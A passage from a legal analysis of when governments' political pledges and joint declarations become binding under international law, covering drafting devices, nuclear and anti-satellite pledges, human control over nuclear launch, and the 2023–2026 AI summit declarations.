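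British officials use "will" as the non-binding replacement for "shall", but the US State Department advises against it because, for the United States, a commitment containing "will" may still be legally binding. The two countries also differ over the title "memorandum of understanding" (MOU). In the House of Lords' 2022 *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, a speaker quoted the British guide as stating that an MOU is not legally binding and that "there is no hybrid". The United States, however, has signed MOUs that it considers binding. Two governments could therefore sign the same text and disagree about whether it is binding, so the State Department tells negotiators to confirm with the other side that it is not.

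Diplomats also like "resolve", which is in none of the three lists. A government that resolves to do something reports its own decision without accepting that it owes anyone the result. Hill recommends "commitments" in place of "obligations", but the change offers less protection than it seems to. The ICJ treated the Doha minutes as a treaty because they listed commitments.

This vocabulary is much less useful to a minister making a unilateral statement. Her statement has no parties, so writing "participants" gains her nothing. "Will" is risky because people ordinarily use it to make promises. Neither Ihlen's answer nor Senegal's assurance about Habré needed "shall" or "undertake".

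### Clauses that a treaty would have

Drafters also omit or replace wording that suggests a legal duty. A clause on entry into force suggests that the text has legal force, as the ICJ reasoned about the memorandum between Kenya and Somalia. Hill recommends that a memorandum "come into operation" on signature instead. He also advises against arbitration clauses, since an arbitrator would have nothing to decide if the text created no legal duties. Participants who want a clause on disputes can promise to settle them by consultation or negotiation. The text should also omit formal endings such as "in witness whereof" and "done at".

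Governments that want a text to stay political do not register it with the UN as a treaty. One of Hollis's model clauses also states that the text's provisions "are not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter. This is useful because one participant might otherwise register the text years later and cite the registration as evidence of a treaty, as Gabon did with the Bata document.

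None of these omissions prevents a unilateral declaration, which can take any form. They also do little to prevent estoppel. Mauritius succeeded in its estoppel claim with undertakings that had no final clauses. But leaving out an arbitration clause always helps the promising state in practice, because it gives a disappointed state one less way to bring the dispute before a judge.

### Disclaimers and conditions

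An express disclaimer is the strongest device because treaties and unilateral declarations both depend on an intention to be bound, which the disclaimer directly denies. It normally settles the status of a joint text, as the Commission's draft conclusions recognise. How far it protects a state depends on its wording. One memorandum among Hill's examples states that it creates no rights or obligations "under international or domestic law". The British arrangement with Rwanda on asylum seekers stated that it would not be binding in international law and, separately, that no individual could enforce it in court.

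A disclaimer protects a state less fully against estoppel, because estoppel does not require an intention to be bound. The disclaimer still makes another state's reliance harder to justify. A government worried about estoppel could add that other states should make their own arrangements and not depend on the pledge.

A disclaimer can also lose its effect if ministers keep repeating the pledge without it. Oyarzábal doubted that later practice could turn a non-binding text into a treaty, but accepted that states might take on separate obligations with the same content. The simplest precaution is to refer back to the original text each time.

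A condition weakens all three kinds of claim because it limits what the state has promised. In 1974 Bangladesh and Burma (now Myanmar) signed minutes about the boundary between their territorial seas, on condition that the boundary would form part of a comprehensive maritime treaty. They had not made that treaty when the dispute reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2012 that the minutes recorded only a conditional understanding. But a condition protects a government only until it is met, and only if its spokesmen keep repeating it, as France found with "in the normal course of events".

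Vague wording has a similar effect. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague to be a legally binding agreement. Under the same rules, though, intention matters more than specificity. Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter are about as general, yet courts or other bodies have held that they create binding obligations. Vague wording also makes estoppel difficult to establish, as it did for Bolivia, but it leaves other governments unable to tell whether the state has kept its word.

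### Who speaks and who signs

A government can try to avoid a legal duty by having a junior official make the promise. This works best against claims based on unilateral declarations or estoppel, because both require authority to speak for the state. Canada's reliance on Hoffman's letter about the Gulf of Maine failed for this reason. It is a poor defence against a treaty. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a text that an American agency signs in its own name can be an international agreement if it meets the usual criteria, and Hollis thinks states may presume that such a treaty makes the whole state responsible. The government also loses the protection if a minister later repeats the official's promise.

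The host of a conference can publish a chair's summary instead of asking delegations to sign a text, so that the words are the chair's own. According to Hollis, participants who only explain their positions, or even list an "agreed view", have not made an agreement, because they have not committed to any future behaviour. A summary is therefore weak evidence of a treaty, and even weaker evidence of a promise by any particular delegation. It protects the host less, because a chair who is also a foreign minister makes a statement for her country if she writes that her own government will test every AI model.

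A guest who disagrees with the summary should say so, although tribunals are reluctant to treat silence as consent. Hollis gives two examples. At joint meetings with Japan, Russia presented a method for setting bonds and recorded it in written protocols, but the law of the sea tribunal refused to find that Japan had accepted it by saying nothing. Another tribunal found no agreement to arbitrate when Jordan did not answer two letters from an Italian ambassador.

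Finally, a state can decline to sign. Hollis recommends this when a government disagrees with the others about whether the text is binding. A state that does not join has no duties under the text, binding or not, but its other statements can still bind it. If a foreign minister refuses to sign a summit declaration and then tells reporters that her country will test every model from 1 January, her country may be closer to having a legal duty than the states that signed.

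### Reasons at home

Governments often choose a non-binding text because a treaty would have to go before their own parliaments, not because they distrust the other side. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 days of scrutiny, but a memorandum of understanding can take effect as soon as ministers sign it. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee objected to the government's use of a memorandum with Rwanda, which contained safeguards for the people Britain planned to send there. Nobody could enforce those safeguards because the memorandum was not legally binding, which the committee called "unacceptable".

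In the United States, the president doesn't need approval from Congress for a non-binding text. The US government values this flexibility but accepts that some subjects need a treaty or another binding agreement, such as the ownership of inventions from a joint project, obligations to share the project's costs, and immunities for staff working abroad. An AI testing partnership could easily involve all three.

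Congress had little information about such texts until 2022, when it amended the Case-Zablocki Act, a 1972 reporting law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes the rules in force since October 2023. Each month the Secretary of State must send Congress the "qualifying" non-binding instruments the government has concluded, with the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish most of them, at least every 120 days. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In 2025 one such request led the department to hand over its diplomatic notes with El Salvador about detaining people removed from the United States.

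The law has large exceptions. It does not cover non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, although the State Department has reported a political understanding on military AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials usually need not submit texts from the regular work of groups such as the G-20 if those texts become public within 30 days. An AI summit declaration might well fall under this rule.

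A unilateral promise by the president probably falls outside the reporting law. Under the regulations, such a promise may sometimes be legally binding, but it does not count as an international agreement. It is not a qualifying instrument either, because those are non-binding and involve a foreign government or other foreign body. Congress could therefore receive the text of a non-binding memorandum but no report of a presidential statement that bound the country.

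Compliance has also been uneven. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, recommended that the department report more promptly and completely. In August a federal court allowed the publisher of *Lawfare*, a national security website, to continue a lawsuit over late and missing texts. Reporting a text late does not change its legal status, but a timely report helps a government that wants to avoid a legal duty show that it regarded the text as political from the start.

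### One sentence in four steps

Suppose the foreign minister wants to announce that her country will test AI models before their release. She speaks for her government alone, and her lawyers begin with the strongest version:

> "From 1 January, my country accepts an obligation under international law, owed to all states, to test, before release here, every AI model that cost over $100 million to train."

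This is a binding unilateral declaration because the speaker has authority, the duty is specific, and the intention to be bound is explicit.

The lawyers first remove the reference to a legal obligation:

> "From 1 January my country will test every AI model that cost over $100 million to train before its release here."

With "will", the government would have to do the same work, but its legal position would be uncertain. In a British-style memorandum, the word would indicate a political commitment. If a single minister made the statement, a judge would have to look at the circumstances. Under a restrictive interpretation, her country would probably not be bound if she was setting out general policy, but it could well be bound if she was answering governments that had asked for an assurance. A neighbour that closed its own laboratory because of the statement could also cite it as a clear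 representation.

Next they add a condition:

> "From 1 January my country will test every AI model that cost over $100 million to train before its release here, as long as parliament funds the tests."

If the pledge was binding without the funding condition, it may still be binding while the money lasts. If parliament cuts the budget, the country can stop without breaking its word, which makes the neighbour's reliance on the pledge harder to defend. The condition also gives a judge some reason to doubt that the minister meant to accept a legal duty at all, since her government has a large say in the budget.

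The third change is to the verb:

> "From 1 January my country intends to test every AI model that cost over $100 million to train before its release here, as long as parliament funds the tests."

The minister is now describing a plan. Her statement would be very unlikely to bind her country, just as the Nicaraguan junta's "firm intention" did not bind Nicaragua. Estoppel also becomes difficult to establish, because a government that changes its plans does not contradict its earlier statement that it had them.

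Last comes the disclaimer:

> "From 1 January, as long as parliament funds the tests, my country intends to test every AI model before its release here if the model cost over $100 million to train. This is a political commitment that creates no rights or obligations under international law."

The sentence already carried little legal duty, so the new words mainly protect the government from an argument that it amounts to a promise when read with other ministers' remarks. They also give the neighbour another warning not to close its laboratory.

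The lawyers could have stopped at the second version and put the disclaimer in front of it. The minister could then have kept "will" and left out the funding condition, normally without creating a legal duty. Other governments could have checked whether the tests took place and complained if they had not. A government that adds "intends" and a budget condition to such a disclaimer is protecting itself more from political criticism than from a court.

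## Arms control pledges made without a treaty, including on AI and nuclear launch

When governments give up a weapon, or a way of using or testing one, they often do so by public promise, without a treaty or the disclaimers that careful drafters recommend. Many of these pledges are specific, which makes them more likely to be legally binding than ordinary political statements. Other states can usually tell whether a government has used a nuclear weapon or blown up a satellite, but the newer pledges on AI are much harder to check.

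### The nuclear powers' assurances of 1995

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire such weapons. Many wanted an assurance in return that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them, but the negotiators could not agree to include one. The issue became urgent in 1995 because a conference opening on 17 April would decide whether to extend the NPT. According to a fact sheet in the State Department's *Clinton Issues Pledge to NPT Non-Nuclear Weapon States* (1995), the five powers had consulted for about a year and agreed that each would issue a national statement shortly before the conference.

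The texts appear in *Security Assurances* (2026), a document collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Four of the five, those of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, are almost identical. Each state said it would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear party to the NPT. Each made an exception for "an invasion or any other attack" on its territory, its forces, its allies or a state to which it had a security commitment, if the attacker acted "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State".

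This exception is fairly wide, since it covers attacks with conventional weapons. It is unclear whether an alliance with a nuclear power is enough by itself, or whether that power must have some part in the attack. The American assurance of 1978 treated an alliance as enough. Britain added in 1995 that its assurance did not apply to a state in material breach of its non-proliferation obligations, and the United States made a similar point in more general terms.

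China went much further. It promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and not to use them against any non-nuclear state "at any time or under any circumstances". This promise has no exceptions, even for states outside the NPT. But China also called for a treaty on the subject in the same declaration, which suggests that it did not regard its promise as a full substitute for one.

The pledge with the most legal language in the collection dates from 1982, when the Soviet Union told the UN General Assembly that it assumed "an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons", effective immediately. Few pledges meet the tests of clarity, publicity and intention so well. Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's obligations, nevertheless dropped the policy from its military doctrine in 1993. It could have argued that the break-up of the Soviet Union was a fundamental change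 of circumstances, a stronger argument than most. No court considered the question, and the International Law Commission did not mention the episode in its commentary on revocation.

### What the other states thought of them

In Resolution 984, adopted on 11 April 1995, the UN Security Council took note "with appreciation" of the five statements. It welcomed them but did not decide that they were binding. Several of the states the assurances were meant to satisfy had already told the Council that they wanted more.

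In the record of the UN Security Council's *3514th Meeting* (1995), states raised different objections. Iran wanted a negotiated, legally binding protocol annexed to the NPT. Ukraine would have preferred a joint declaration, with a way to monitor whether the nuclear powers kept to it. India, which had refused to join the NPT, called the draft resolution "riddled with ifs and buts" and accused the nuclear powers of canvassing for votes to extend the treaty. Romania was more positive, but the quality it praised in the declarations was their "significant political weight".

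In 1995 Egypt's representative, Nabil Elaraby, recalled that three nuclear powers had made similar declarations in 1968. He dismissed those as statements of intent that nothing prevented the powers from withdrawing. Three years later, he warned the International Law Commission against holding states to unguarded statements in the Security Council. In both cases, he wanted governments to be bound only by commitments they had knowingly accepted as law.

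These reactions count against binding force under the Commission's third principle, but the Nuclear Tests cases show that they are not decisive. Like Australia and New Zealand in 1974, the sceptics had a reason to play down what they had been offered, because admitting it was binding would have weakened their demand for something better.

The same scepticism makes estoppel difficult to establish. In May 1995 the NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely, as the nuclear powers wanted. A non-nuclear state could argue that it conferred this benefit in reliance on the assurances, and the Chagos tribunal accepted that conferring a benefit was enough. But a government that had called the assurances inadequate in April would struggle to show that they persuaded it to agree to the extension.

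Ukraine had a better example of reliance, with unusually clear evidence of why a state gave something up, though it concerned earlier promises. It told the Council that the memorandum it signed in Budapest in December 1994 with the United States, Britain and Russia, together with separate statements by France and China, had been a principal factor in its parliament's decision to join the NPT.

### The Commission's changing verdict

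The Commission's rapporteur, Rodríguez Cedeño, was inclined to consider the assurances legally binding, because a vague and conditional promise can still be a legal one (International Law Commission, 1999). He doubted only whether they were fully independent of existing treaties, since the nuclear powers make similar promises in protocols to the treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones. In 2002 Rodríguez Cedeño still thought the assurances might be binding, as several members of the Commission had suggested.

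By 2005 he had changed his mind. In that year's United Nations report, which drew on a contribution by Alain Pellet, he concluded that the pledges were mainly political. One reason was that the nuclear powers had told the ICJ, in the proceedings for its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, that using such weapons would sometimes be lawful. This argument is weak because a state can believe it has a right and still promise not to exercise it, as France did with its atmospheric tests.

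The other reason was the attitude of the states concerned, including those that gave the assurances. In 2006 the International Law Commission added in a footnote to its principles that the content of the assurances justified the non-nuclear states' scepticism. It did not explain why, but it probably had the exceptions in mind. An assurance with exceptions can still be a promise, however, and China's has no exceptions. The Commission did not doubt the speakers' authority, since elsewhere in the commentary it listed the American and Russian statements among declarations by ministers whose capacity to commit the state nobody had questioned.

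The verdict also doesn't fit France well. In a report to the NPT's other parties, France (2014) described its 1995 assurance as a commitment that it "considers" legally binding, and wrote that it was fully bound and would apply the assurance in good faith. Governments rarely state their intention to be bound so plainly. But France added that its commitments do not affect the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. If that allows it to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear attacker, the proviso is wider than the 1995 exception and removes much of the assurance's value. In a more recent policy statement, France (2025) wrote of "strong commitments" that its president had reaffirmed, and of guarantees to more than a hundred states through the protocols on nuclear-weapon-free zones.

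France's assurance therefore seems to be a binding unilateral declaration, at least on the terms France accepts. It is less certain whether the other nuclear states' assurances are binding, and non-nuclear states still want a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances* reports that the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where states negotiate such treaties, has not convened a special committee on these assurances since 1999. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation on the Issue of Negative Security Assurances* (2025) called the issue urgent and a "low-hanging fruit" of nuclear disarmament.

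### The pledge not to destroy satellites in tests

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without first going into orbit. Destroying a satellite this way leaves debris that can hit other spacecraft. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Today, 2022) cites a count of 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. Russia carried out one in November 2021. Eleven months later, debris from that test threatened to hit the International Space Station (Carpanelli, *Towards a Ban of Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Weapons Tests*, 2023).

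On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced at a base in California that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile ...". The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) said the government wanted to establish this as a new international norm and called on other nations to make similar commitments.

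The promise is clear but narrow. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2022) pointed out that the wording still allows the United States to test such missiles against simulated targets. The promise also covers only testing, so the United States could destroy an enemy's satellite in war without breaking it. It does not cover jamming satellites or attacking them with other spacecraft. A breach would be hard to hide, and the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

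Some lawyers concluded at once that the pledge was binding. The Outer Space Institute's *Statement on the US Destructive ASAT Missile Test Ban* (2022) argues that a declaration binds a state towards all others if a competent authority makes it in clear and specific terms, but it omits the main requirement, an intention to be bound. McGill University's *Commentary on the US commitment not to conduct direct-ascent anti-satellite testing* considers intention and also finds the pledge binding. It argues that Harris could commit the United States because she chaired the National Space Council, and that the American campaign for rules in space supports reading her words as a legal commitment.

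The argument about authority is persuasive. A vice president's office alone does not empower her to bind the state, but Harris was speaking within her area of responsibility, and the White House itself published the pledge. The argument about the campaign for rules is weaker. A government that hopes to "establish" a norm by example apparently thinks the norm does not exist yet, and states often use "norms of responsible behavior" as an alternative to law.

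Other states copied the pledge in rather different ways. Volynskaya (2023), in *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms*, collected the statements of 35 countries, including all 27 members of the European Union. A selection shows the variety:

| State and date | Who made the statement | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, May 2022 | its mission in Geneva, on social media | "joined the US pledge" |
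| New Zealand, July 2022 | foreign minister | "will not conduct" such tests |
| Japan, September 2022 | foreign ministry | "decided not to conduct" them |
| Germany, September 2022 | representative at the Conference on Disarmament | a "politically binding voluntary commitment" |
| Australia, October 2022 | three ministers jointly | "commits to never conduct" them |
| France, November 2022 | foreign and defence ministries | "formally pledges" not to conduct them |
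| Netherlands, February 2023 | foreign minister | "commits", "from this moment on" |
| 21 other EU members, 2023 | joint EU paper | "commit not to conduct" them |

Only Germany stated what kind of commitment it was making. Volynskaya thinks there is a good argument that the other 34 pledges can create legal obligations, though she adds that each needs separate examination. She finds that authorised speakers made the pledges in clear wording, without escape clauses, and that no other state opposed them. But she infers the intention to be bound largely from the word "commit", which governments also use for political promises. The lack of opposition also proves little, because no state had a reason to object when another gave up tests that would have endangered everyone's satellites.

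The Dutch and Australian pledges look strongest, since foreign ministers made them and worded them as permanent or immediate commitments. The EU paper is weaker because its members share one sentence in a joint text. That sentence includes Germany but omits the German qualification. A claimant could compare this with how France's proviso disappeared from its statements in 1974, but Germany had described its commitment as political from the start and never withdrew that description.

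Many of these countries also gave up very little. New Zealand's foreign minister said that her country had no such missiles and was not developing any. A state can bind itself not to do something it cannot do, but other states are unlikely to change their plans because of such a promise. The American pledge matters most in practice, and some Americans regret it. Listner, in *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban*, argued that the United States had sacrificed its freedom of action for political convenience, without considering that others would not reciprocate. The pledge is not conditional on reciprocity, so if it is binding, other states' failure to reciprocate would not obviously justify revoking it.

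In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on destructive tests of this kind. The Secure World Foundation (2024) reports a vote of 155 to 9 and counts 37 countries that had made the pledge by October 2023, so most of the states that voted for the resolution had not made the pledge by then. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), some developing states lacked the expertise to judge the technical and legal implications of a commitment. Those governments apparently thought a pledge might have legal effect.

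The resolution does not bind states by itself. France seems to have thought the pledges were not enough. When it welcomed the American announcement in April 2022, it said it would keep seeking "a legally binding universal standard", as Arms Control Today reported. Destructive tests remain rare, according to New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026), but governments are turning to jamming, cyberattacks and manoeuvres in orbit, which the pledge does not cover.

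### Nuclear testing moratoria

Pledges to stop nuclear testing are backed by a treaty that is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. France ratified it in 1998 and also dismantled its test sites in the Pacific. The restraint of states that have not ratified it depends largely on national moratoria, which the United States has observed since 1992 and China since 1996.

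"Moratorium" ordinarily means a suspension, so a government that announces one on nuclear testing has usually kept the possibility of testing again. In 1993 President Clinton tied the American moratorium to other countries' restraint. India announced a voluntary moratorium after its tests of May 1998 and said it was willing to move towards formalising it in law, which implies that it did not think it had already done so. These statements are less likely to be legally binding than the French ones of 1974, which concerned an end to atmospheric tests rather than a pause.

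Recent events show that this restraint is conditional. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, saying that it wanted to match the American position and would not test unless the United States did. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for a test. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied.

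If the United States resumed explosive testing, other governments would have a better argument from its signature of the test-ban treaty than from its moratorium. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before ratification, unless it has made clear that it will not become a party. In 2016 the five nuclear powers jointly acknowledged that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty. The United States could try to escape this duty by announcing that it no longer intended to ratify, but it would have to do so before testing.

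### Human control over nuclear weapons

The most specific promises on military AI concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France said in a joint paper to a conference of the NPT's parties that, consistent with long-standing policy, they would maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Each also has its own policy. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, and the United States promised in its nuclear policy review that October to keep a human "in the loop".

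The three governments had authority to make this promise, made it in public and attached no exceptions. They addressed it to the NPT's parties, most of which have an interest in preventing a launch by a machine. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, called it a clear and strong commitment and urged China and Russia to make a similar statement.

A system that launched missiles with no human decision would plainly break the promise. The wording is less clear if software analyses radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends a response, which a president with six minutes to decide then approves. A human has made the decision, but based almost entirely on the software's work. The three governments promised human "involvement" in that work too, but did not say how much. A judge who interpreted the promise restrictively would probably find it enough that an officer checked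 the software's conclusion, even hurriedly.

Other states could not easily check whether a nuclear power had kept a promise of human control over nuclear launch, because states keep their nuclear command systems secret. They can detect the orbital debris from an anti-satellite missile test, but they would have to trust what a nuclear power said about its software. This does not prevent the promise from being binding, but it makes reliance on it less plausible.

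The reference to long-standing policy also matters because a government that describes its existing policy has not necessarily promised other states to keep it, as the ICJ's treatment of Nicaragua's election plan shows. But in 1974 the court held that France was bound by its statements about a policy it had already chosen.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House account. China published a similar account. No one could have spoken with more authority than the two presidents, and China had not made such a statement before. But affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, and the presidents signed nothing. The statement also covers only the decision itself, not the information on which a president bases it.

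A lawyer trying to hold the United States to its promise would read all its statements together, following the approach of 1974. The statements concern one subject, span more than two years and include a president's. In December 2024 Congress also added to the annual defence law a policy that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The American government would answer that, unlike France in 1974, it was not being sued over the subject. That answer would probably succeed, but the promise of human control comes closer to a binding unilateral declaration than any other pledge on military AI.

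### Declarations on military AI

The broader texts are much less likely to bind anyone. In February 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. It is labelled political in its title, and the State Department described its contents as non-legally binding guidelines. The endorsing states agreed on what they "should" do, such as testing military AI systems properly and training the people who use them. The February version also contained the line about human control of nuclear weapons, but the United States left it out of the revised version that November. A state that wanted to rely on that line would have to cite the NPT paper instead.

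The United States had launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Governments there, including the United States and China, endorsed a separate "call to action". At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" that again mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, though its president affirmed the same idea in Lima two months later. At the third, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. These texts created no legal duties, so the falling support does not change any state's legal obligations, but it suggests that the major military powers now avoid even political commitments in this form.

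In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. The American vote did not withdraw the promise of 2022, since a state can oppose a resolution for many reasons, including its wording on disarmament. But a judge deciding whether the United States intended that promise to be legally binding would take the vote into account.

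## The AI summit declarations from 2023 to 2026

Governments have issued joint texts on civilian AI at four large summits since November 2023, and at a smaller meeting in Paris in November 2026. The texts mostly use the cautious vocabulary that treaty lawyers recommend for political texts, but the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts omit the disclaimer that those lawyers also recommend. The legal status of these texts therefore depends on their verbs, on what they would require signatories to do, and on how the signatories behaved afterwards.

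| Text | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | no leading AI power |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | about 60 countries at first | United States, Britain |
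| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | more than 80 countries | no leading AI power |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | United States, China, Japan |

### Bletchley

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023), the participating countries agreed to identify the risks and opportunities of AI, build a global understanding of frontier risks and collaborate on research. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, and the only later summit declaration they both endorsed was New Delhi's.

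In the most demanding sentence, the states "resolve to support" an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. That sentence sets no deadline, budget or minimum contribution. The states also accepted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks.

A lawyer arguing that this sentence has legal force could start from Virally's point that a legal duty can be very loose. The governments had authority, acted in public and did not deny that the text was binding. On that view, a state that openly obstructed the research network would break at least a minimal duty of support.

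But "resolve" is a cautious verb, and nothing else in the declaration suggests that the states meant to owe each other this support. A state could satisfy the sentence by funding a single research fellowship. The declaration is not a treaty, and it would be odd to treat it as 28 unilateral declarations when all the participants share the wording. Estoppel does not apply either, because no state could work out from the text what support to expect.

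Britain also published a chair's statement on a session where a smaller group of leaders discussed safety testing of AI models. In Seoul, leaders wrote that they were "acknowledging" that statement, which falls well short of adopting it as their own promise.

### Seoul

The leaders' texts from Seoul are worded even more cautiously. In the Declaration, published with the other two texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders "support" efforts to create AI safety institutes and "strive to promote" cooperation between them. In the annexed Statement of Intent, they "intend to coordinate" their work, which "may include" steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate". The UK government published the annex, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety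 Science* (2024), as a "policy paper". Virally would have called the annex a declaration of intent, which is weaker than a political commitment.

Ministers went a little further the next day. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The deadline is unusual, but a state that missed it would not have broken a promise, because the ministers stated only a plan to collaborate and an ambition to develop proposals.

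The ministers used stronger language elsewhere, saying they were "committed" to promoting AI education and to supporting advances in AI and an environment favourable to innovation. In the section on safety and the paragraph on risk thresholds, they mostly chose "recognize", "encourage", "aim" and "plan". They used the strongest verb for the promises that were hardest to break, and a judge who compared the passages would conclude that they had deliberately avoided it on safety.

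The best argument for binding force comes from what Britain, a co-host, told the press. The UK government's release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, begins its headline points with "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". It then describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

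The release could not bind the other 26 countries, because a British ministry has no authority to speak for them. Donelan may have had authority to bind Britain under the ICJ's judgment on the Rwandan justice minister, because she was speaking publicly within her field. Her word "will" could also be read as a commitment. But a restrictive interpretation leaves very little of the promise. Donelan was explaining a text in which the ministers had written "plan", and the release directed readers to that text. She also promised only to collaborate, which Britain could not do alone.

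The deadline passed without the proposals. TVC News reported that governments and companies had expected the Paris summit to define "red lines" for AI, but that Paris "went the other way". The participants commended the earlier summits and did not mention the missing thresholds. In the dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the ICJ gave weight to the parties' failure to invoke their supposed treaty when it would have helped them. The silence in Paris is weaker evidence, since summit hosts prefer not to embarrass their guests, but it also suggests that the participants did not consider the commitment legally binding.

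China took part in the Seoul summit in person and, according to the British government, joined the discussions on safety, but it did not endorse the Ministerial Statement. Its attendance does not amount to consent, so it has no political or legal duties under that text.

### Paris and New Delhi

The signatories of the Paris Statement of February 2025 included China, France and India. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports 61 first signatories, while The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports 58 countries. The difference hardly matters for a political text that others may join later, but governments making a treaty normally take more care to establish who the parties are.

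The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the text as it stood three days before the summit. It is made on behalf of "participants", who include civil society, companies and researchers as well as governments. A footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI. Much of it reports what the participants "have launched" or "have discussed" rather than promising future action. In the most demanding sentence on safety, the participants say they "will keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity and continue their work on transparency. "Will" is a fairly strong verb, but the sentence sets no standard for how much work would be enough.

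The participants also reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. This is the best candidate for a legal duty in the Paris text, because it is easy to tell whether the two bodies exist. However, the states had already made the commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the UN in September 2024, and no single government could carry it out. The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, so there is nothing left to enforce.

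The participants described the commitments launched at Bletchley and Seoul as "voluntary". This suggests that they did not regard those commitments as law, though they may have been thinking mainly of the companies' pledges. The word could also mean only that nobody can force a state to make such a commitment, which is true of every unilateral declaration. A declaration is binding only if the state is not free to stop performing it.

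The governments that stayed out did not say they feared a legal duty. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, TVC News reported. Britain also cited its national interest, according to The Brussels Times. It seems to have wanted a more demanding text. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A government can object to the policy in a text without thinking the text is legally binding, so these refusals are weak evidence of the text's legal status.

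The Paris AI summit offered little on safety to object to. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, described discussions of risk as "excised" from the programme. Organisations that wanted to present safety frameworks and security threats hired rooms in hotels.

The United States and Britain, which had not signed the 2025 Paris statement, joined the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI. Its main initiatives include a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, and the states labelled them voluntary and non-binding. Under the International Law Commission's draft conclusions, such an express label is normally enough to show that a text is not legally binding.

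The New Delhi declaration is neither a treaty nor a set of unilateral promises, and a state that relied on an initiative labelled voluntary would do so at its own risk. A claimant could argue that if the states labelled certain initiatives non-binding, they must have meant the rest of the declaration to bind. Some members of the Commission worried about this inference. The argument would be weak here because the rest of the declaration mainly recognises the importance of various goals.

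### The Paris Call

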